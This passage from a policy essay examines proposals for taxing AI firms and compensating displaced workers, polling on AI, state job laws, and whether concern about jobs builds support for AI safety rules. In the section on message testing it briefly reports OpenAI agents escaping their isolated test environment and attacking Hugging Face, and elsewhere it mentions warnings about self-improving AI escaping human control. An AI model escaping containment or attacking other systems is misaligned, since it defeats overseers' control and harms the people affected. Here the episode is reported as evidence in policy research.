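Proposals to make AI companies pay are more ambitious, and none has become law. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would tax big technology companies and put the money into an AI Horizon Fund. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say the fund would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.

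One of those supporters, the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, made both fairness arguments for such a law. He said that companies that profit from AI have an obligation to the workers it displaces, and that those workers lose their jobs "through no fault of their own". The bill taxes technology companies to compensate displaced workers, which is different from taxing automation. A bank that replaced its tellers with software it had bought would not directly pay a tax that fell only on the software's seller.

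Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to raise taxes on companies, investors, and the data centres and other facilities behind AI, Garekar reports. She argues that Americans should share in the technology's success, which would apply even if AI displaced no workers.

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public part ownership of the AI industry through a one-time 50 per cent tax on each company's stock. Americans would receive $1,000 a year from the government's stake, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). If all of the roughly 340 million Americans received this, the payments would total about $340 billion a year.

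Sanders argues that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so its wealth should benefit everyone. On this view a pensioner has as strong a claim as a laid-off translator, because both helped create that knowledge, and so both would receive the same amount. A payment of $1,000 would replace about a thirtieth of the $30,000 salary shown for the factory workers in Magistro and colleagues' tables. The fund addresses a complaint about who gets rich from AI but offers little to the people who lose work.

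Public ownership also had some support in the White House. Garekar reported in June that President Trump was preparing to meet the leaders of top AI firms to discuss government equity stakes, an idea that would once have seemed fringe. However, the accord that Trump announced with technology leaders in late September was only a voluntary promise to "self-police" the development of AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

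A public stake would also give the government a conflict of interest. As a shareholder, it would gain when AI companies sold more systems, including those that replace workers. If it came to rely on the dividends, it might hesitate to limit layoffs caused by AI.

### The companies' own proposals

AI companies have themselves offered to share the gains. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, summarises the main proposals. An OpenAI paper from April 2026 suggested a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a tax on robots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the package to the New Deal, the American economic reforms of the 1930s.

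In an October 2025 policy paper, Anthropic raised the possibility of sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and "Automation Adjustment Assistance", which would copy a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The United States has no such programme today for people displaced by machines, although Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 largely to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation.

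The essay praises the research behind these papers but argues that such offers cannot settle the matter. One reason it gives is that Americans won earlier social contracts through conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from rival populist movements that threatened something more radical. The essay also questions the companies' legitimacy. It compares a deal drafted by the firms that cause the disruption, partly to preserve their own position, to one side's settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun.

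Free Systems expects the companies' offers to look small if mass layoffs come. Voters might then demand bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and much higher taxes than the companies have in mind. Because nobody yet knows whether losses on that scale will happen, the essay argues that companies should focus on measurement, such as data on how customers use AI and indicators of displacement. Affected people could use that information when they bargain.

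The objection about legitimacy is stronger than the one about history. Roosevelt's advisers did prepare proposals before the public had agreed on them, and somebody has to write the first draft. A legislature can still ask for more than OpenAI offers, and the offer makes it harder for the company to argue later that a robot tax is unthinkable. The danger is that companies get to define which options seem reasonable. The 32-hour week is an example, because in Churchill and colleagues' survey the Australians most worried about job losses supported taxes on technology companies and a basic income but not limits on working hours.

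Better measurement may also be harder to get than the essay implies. New York asked employers directly and learned nothing. AI companies can see how customers use their systems, but they may not know which ones then dismissed staff.

### Why the law lags behind the polls

Retraining is the most popular policy, but the Trump administration has cut federal programmes that teach workers new skills, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Garekar. State rules on disclosure and human oversight match some of what people say they want, though it is harder to show that the rules were a response to the polls.

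Organised support seems to have mattered more. Unions sponsored all five of the Californian job laws described above. Sponsorship did not guarantee success, though. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of Senate Bill 947 in 2025, and legislators removed most of the costly provisions from Senate Bill 951. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, said that companies had spent millions of dollars to defeat the laws. She speaks for the winning side, but each new draft of Senate Bill 951 did reduce employers' duties.

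Garekar points to further obstacles. Technology companies are major political donors, unions represent only part of the white-collar workforce at risk, and the jobs lost to AI are scattered, whereas factory closures once devastated particular towns. A congressman has an obvious reason to act when his district loses its largest plant, but it is much less clear whom he should help when forty companies each employ three fewer clerks.

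Free Systems attributes this to the low priority voters gave AI and to disagreement over details. Broad questions about regulation drew bipartisan support, but that support fell away as the questions became more specific. The essay's review of state bills found that Democrats mostly wanted to limit surveillance and automated hiring and firing decisions, while Republicans preferred data collection and workforce planning. The essay predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people clearly blame AI, though it concedes that the threshold is arbitrary.

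Lawmakers also lack the facts that would justify stronger action. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that a bipartisan pair of senators pushed for better data in July, while experts suggested that changes to people's tasks might matter more than mass unemployment. There is reason to wait, because a law written for the wrong problem can do harm. But proof could take a long time to arrive if it has to come from employers who don't report why they cut jobs.

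Congress may also limit what states can do. By the time of Toscano and Stone's poll, Republican leaders had twice failed to add a block on state AI rules to other legislation. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If such a law covered the workplace, it could suspend California's new rules soon after they took effect. It would also go against the wishes of the 62 per cent who want states to be free to regulate.

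Demand has turned into rules fastest where people could vote on them directly. Voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Earlier reports put the count at 40 of 41. The measures did not need a legislative sponsor or a governor's signature, and companies that wanted to build could not get them narrowed in committee.

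Any bills about jobs that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Gioino reports that Sanders is set to chair the Senate committee that received the Clarity Act in 2025. That bill has better prospects than a tax because it has sponsors from both parties and only requires companies to report figures. Trump could still veto it, and the current version sets no fine for companies that ignore it.

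## Does concern about jobs strengthen support for AI safety policy?

Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, and most also want it to keep AI under human control. It is much less clear whether worrying about jobs increases support for AI safety policy, meaning rules that keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent severe harm. Such rules might, for example, require companies to test a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. That test would not help a translator whose clients have switched to software, so if her anger leads her to support it, the connection must be indirect.

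### Allies, rivals or a blunt reaction

Some campaigners hope that anger about jobs will build a majority that also backs safety rules. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note that years of warnings about human extinction have not produced a mass movement, while people already care about their jobs and their children. They argue that if campaigners start with these concerns, AI will matter more to voters, and politicians who hear complaints about several issues will pass laws that reach beyond the original complaint. They compare this with the way worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into "the environment". They don't think this will happen automatically, and warn that campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

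The argument works better for its main example, chatbots and suicide, than for jobs. A law passed after a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself might require safety tests, independent audits and liability for damage. Regulators could later apply the same requirements to a system that helps someone build a weapon. But software that replaces a team of clerks is doing what its buyer wanted, so a safety test would find nothing wrong with it. The usual remedies for displacement, such as retraining or a tax on automation, don't give regulators practice inspecting AI systems.

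A rival view is that worry about jobs draws attention away from AI safety, because legislators have limited time and a committee that spends its session on layoff notices has less left for dangerous systems. Critics of the AI safety movement have long argued the reverse, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If attention is that scarce, the distraction should work in both directions.

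A more pessimistic prediction is that anger will produce crude restrictions that help neither workers nor safety. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He argues that the longer Washington puts off serious policy, the more likely it is to respond hastily to a crisis with measures that fail to protect Americans and cripple the country's AI industry. He instead favors safety tests, income support for displaced workers and stricter controls on technology exports to China, and sees no inherent tension between these aims.

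Events so far only partly support McGuire. The local votes against data centres in November were blunt measures that neither saved office jobs nor required anyone to test an AI system. State legislatures have tended to do too little, as when California's legislators reduced a strong layoff bill to an extra line on a form.

### Two majorities in one poll

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Most of the rest were content with the pace. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

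Respondents also rated how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. The table combines Labow's account with the Associated Press report in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

| Aim | Adults who call it extremely or very important | Party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Little |
| Protecting American workers | About 8 in 10 | Little |
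| Growing the economy | Most | Republicans higher |
| Minimising environmental harm | Most | Democrats higher |
| Promoting innovation | About half | Little |
| Competing with China | Slightly under half | Republicans higher |

The parties differed more on how fast AI was moving than on whether humans should control it. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said it was moving too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. Many Republicans evidently want humans in control of AI without wanting it to slow down.

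The two large majorities don't show that concern about jobs causes concern about control, or even how closely the two are related. If exactly 80 per cent of adults chose each aim, the share who chose both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. It would be 64 per cent if the two choices were unrelated.

Even a close match between concern about jobs and support for AI safety policy could have another explanation. Someone who distrusts technology companies may want protection from them on every front. Others may tell pollsters that most worthy aims are important. People may also have worried about runaway machines long before they worried about their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but he did not say that either worry led to the other.

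On these figures, at least 60 per cent of adults want both help with jobs and human control of AI. That is a majority, so the reason they want both may not matter to a politician seeking votes. It matters a great deal to anyone who expects layoffs to increase support for safety rules. If people want human control for reasons unrelated to jobs, a wave of layoffs would increase demand for help with jobs but would not change support for safety rules.

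Another poll, reported by the polling firm Verasight in 2026, hints that job worries alone don't create demand for regulation. In it, 78 per cent of respondents were concerned about job losses, and this concern was more evenly spread across demographic groups than anything else in the survey. Yet Democrats wanted considerably stronger regulation than Republicans. If worry about jobs were the main source of that demand, equally worried groups should want roughly the same level of regulation.

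The majorities also don't treat AI as a high priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so he had reason to want AI to rank higher.

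### Do warnings crowd each other out?

The best experimental evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about harms AI already causes, or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

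Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
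| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would matter a lot | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

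Reading about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one. It did not make them take present harms less seriously, and in February it made those harms seem more plausible too. The only sign that it distracted people from present harms is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

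Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that fear of catastrophe does not weaken concern about AI's present harms, but they did not test whether concern about jobs strengthens support for safety policy. No participants read a story about layoffs and then said whether AI companies should have to test their systems. Job losses were also only one of the present harms covered, alongside bias and misinformation, and the ratings measured beliefs about risk, which can change without a matching change in support for a law.

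Concern about one AI risk could distract institutions from others even if it doesn't distract individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, notes that the experiments don't settle which risks get funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On public debate, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown while talk of existential risk has spread. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, advises readers to assume that such claims are false in general.

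That seems right for individuals but less certain for a legislature, where time spent on one bill can't be spent on another. California's record is somewhat reassuring. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a safety bill for the most advanced AI systems. But in 2026, the same year he signed the state's new job laws, he told state authorities to draw up safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for such systems, according to Sacchi and Buzzelli.

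### Testing messages about jobs and safety

Campaigners have directly compared messages about jobs with messages about safety. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

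The method only ranks messages against each other. The top-ranked message might still fail to get people to sign a petition, as a politician's warning about jobs did in the petition experiment. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar problem in focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Messages about inequality ranked poorly, although an argument about inequality did change people's views in Jeffrey's British experiment. The designs differ a great deal, since the ranking came from people choosing between slogans, while Jeffrey's participants read a full argument. Still, the poor ranking suggests that job messages do well because people fear losing work, not necessarily because they think someone has wronged them.

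Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing whether one concern leads to the other. In July and August 2026 the firm played scripts about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they were reacting. The recommended script opens with present problems, starting with jobs, then moves to emerging dangers and finally to catastrophe. It ends with six proposals:

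- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a way to switch AI off in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

Respondents supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may therefore not need to fear catastrophe, or be angry about jobs, to support such rules.

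Making catastrophe seem plausible was harder. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, but these did not convince conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI agents that escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most respondents had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this concrete failure of control had a large persuasive effect. It describes no version of the script that left out jobs, so its results can't show whether mentioning jobs helped. The results also come from small groups, in a project that aimed to find a persuasive case for regulation.

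UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang told three groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People told to expect it soon were not significantly more alarmed than people told to expect it decades later. Menon and Zhang conclude that making the threat seem closer may not build support for regulation or safety nets. People may react differently now that employers are citing AI in layoff announcements.

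Two experiments described earlier had opposite results. Using ChatGPT made British adults more supportive of training for workers but less supportive of limiting AI, whereas workers who felt threatened by a video of AI doing their job wanted more regulation. Support for regulation may depend on whether people are worried for themselves or for others, although the workers in the second experiment may have wanted to slow automation, not make AI safer.

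None of the experiments above directly tested whether concern about jobs increases support for AI safety policy, though such a test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a story about AI layoffs, a story about AI agents escaping a test, both or neither, and then ask whether they support a rule that would not protect jobs, such as mandatory testing for dangerous abilities. If the layoff story alone raised support for the rule, that would be evidence of the effect.

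### The dispute over slowing AI

Sacchi and Buzzelli trace the autumn's argument about AI safety to 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape meaningful human control. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must improve AI's abilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading firms, and international cooperation.

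Altman and Musk responded favourably to the proposal. President Trump rejected new guardrails because he thought they would help China, while Chinese officials described the proposal as an American attempt to hold their country back. Trump's objection appeals to a priority that Republicans rate more highly than Democrats do, so it could win over Republicans who would otherwise favour tighter control. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups also worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

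Trump is not in a strong position to lead public opinion on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how he was handling it. Democrats had hardly any advantage, since 23 per cent trusted them more, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

Jobs have played a small part in the companies' proposals. Amodei's first essay lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, together with loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists five of them under headings that don't mention jobs: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced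 systems.

Sacchi and Buzzelli call this agenda comparatively narrow. They accept that losing control of AI would be a profound danger, but argue that AI that stays under full control can still do serious harm, for example through military targeting or by shifting income from workers to owners and from some workers to others. They add that voters may come to judge political parties on how they regulate AI.

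The criticism is descriptively accurate, but a safety law doesn't have to deal with every effect of AI, and a narrow bill may be easier to pass. AI companies have published separate proposals for sharing the gains. Slower progress would also give some workers longer to adjust, at least in jobs that today's systems can't do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes the risks of AI worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks of a potential $30 trillion market. A market that large would have to include a lot of work that people are now paid to do. Someone worried about her job might reasonably hesitate to join a safety campaign whose most prominent supporter expects to profit from replacing her. Conservatives' weak response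 to warnings from company leaders suggests that some people do have this kind of doubt.

### Unions and safety advocates

American unions do not agree with one another on AI, let alone with safety advocates. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that the electrical workers' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in opposing moratoriums on data centre construction. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, found that the building trades are already benefiting from the work data centres bring. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, describes many unions that see reasons to back the industry despite its leaders' predictions of mass job losses.

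Other unions want limits on AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want to require a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and driverless trucks. The AFL-CIO is asking states to restrict worker surveillance and forbid AI from making health care decisions without human oversight. Arthur Wheaton of Cornell University told Bomey that many unions will support AI if it comes with training and doesn't replace people. Unions gave earlier machines similar conditional acceptance.

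Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, is the clearest case of a union leader adopting the safety argument. In September she called on policymakers to make AI safety the priority and said that warnings of rogue AI agents dominating humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. She based her case on the danger of the systems themselves.

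Construction unions could in theory form a stronger alliance. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that growing public opposition gives the unions that build data centres leverage to demand concessions from AI companies on safety, job protection and profit-sharing. But electricians would have to risk their own contracts for office workers in other unions or in none, and their partnership with OpenAI suggests they would rather protect those contracts.

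Safety advocates haven't offered workers much in return for their support. The Engagious script begins with jobs to win the audience's trust, but none of its six proposals would help someone who had lost a job. A union negotiating over a bill would notice this, though an audience in an hour-long focus group might not.

### When a safe system still replaces workers

The two aims can conflict, as in the fight over driverless trucks. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the whole point of robotaxis is to get rid of the driver, at the expense of public safety. The companies reply that human drivers kill and injure too many people to keep them once the technology is safer. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the driverless-truck company Aurora, says trucking is also dangerous and damages drivers' health.

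This dispute is about road accidents rather than AI escaping human control, but the same reasoning applies. If regulators tested a driverless truck and found that it crashed half as often as a human driver, people who objected only on safety grounds should want it on the road, even though the driver would still lose his job. A union that had argued mainly about safety would lose its best argument just as the threat to its members became real.

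The same could happen with office work. Workers' most common objection to AI is that it is unreliable. Better testing and better methods for making AI follow instructions would answer that objection, and employers would be more willing to hand work to AI they trust. Successful safety policy could therefore speed up displacement.

Policies that protect jobs can be irrelevant to AI safety. A tax on replacing clerks would apply equally to harmless scheduling software and to a system capable of cyberattacks, and an AI company could train a dangerous model without laying anyone off.

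Some measures partly serve both job protection and AI safety. Requiring a person to approve important decisions preserves some work and lets someone stop a bad decision, although one reviewer may replace twenty people who used to make those decisions. Slower AI development would give regulators and workers more time. A moratorium on data centres might also slow the training of larger systems, but it would take work from the building trades.

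Safety advocates could also back income support for displaced workers in return for unions backing compulsory tests. McGuire's combination of policies would allow this trade, which doesn't require people who worry about jobs to start worrying about safety. But each side would have to spend effort on something its own members may not care about. The AP-NORC poll can't show whether they would do so, because respondents could call both aims important without giving up either.
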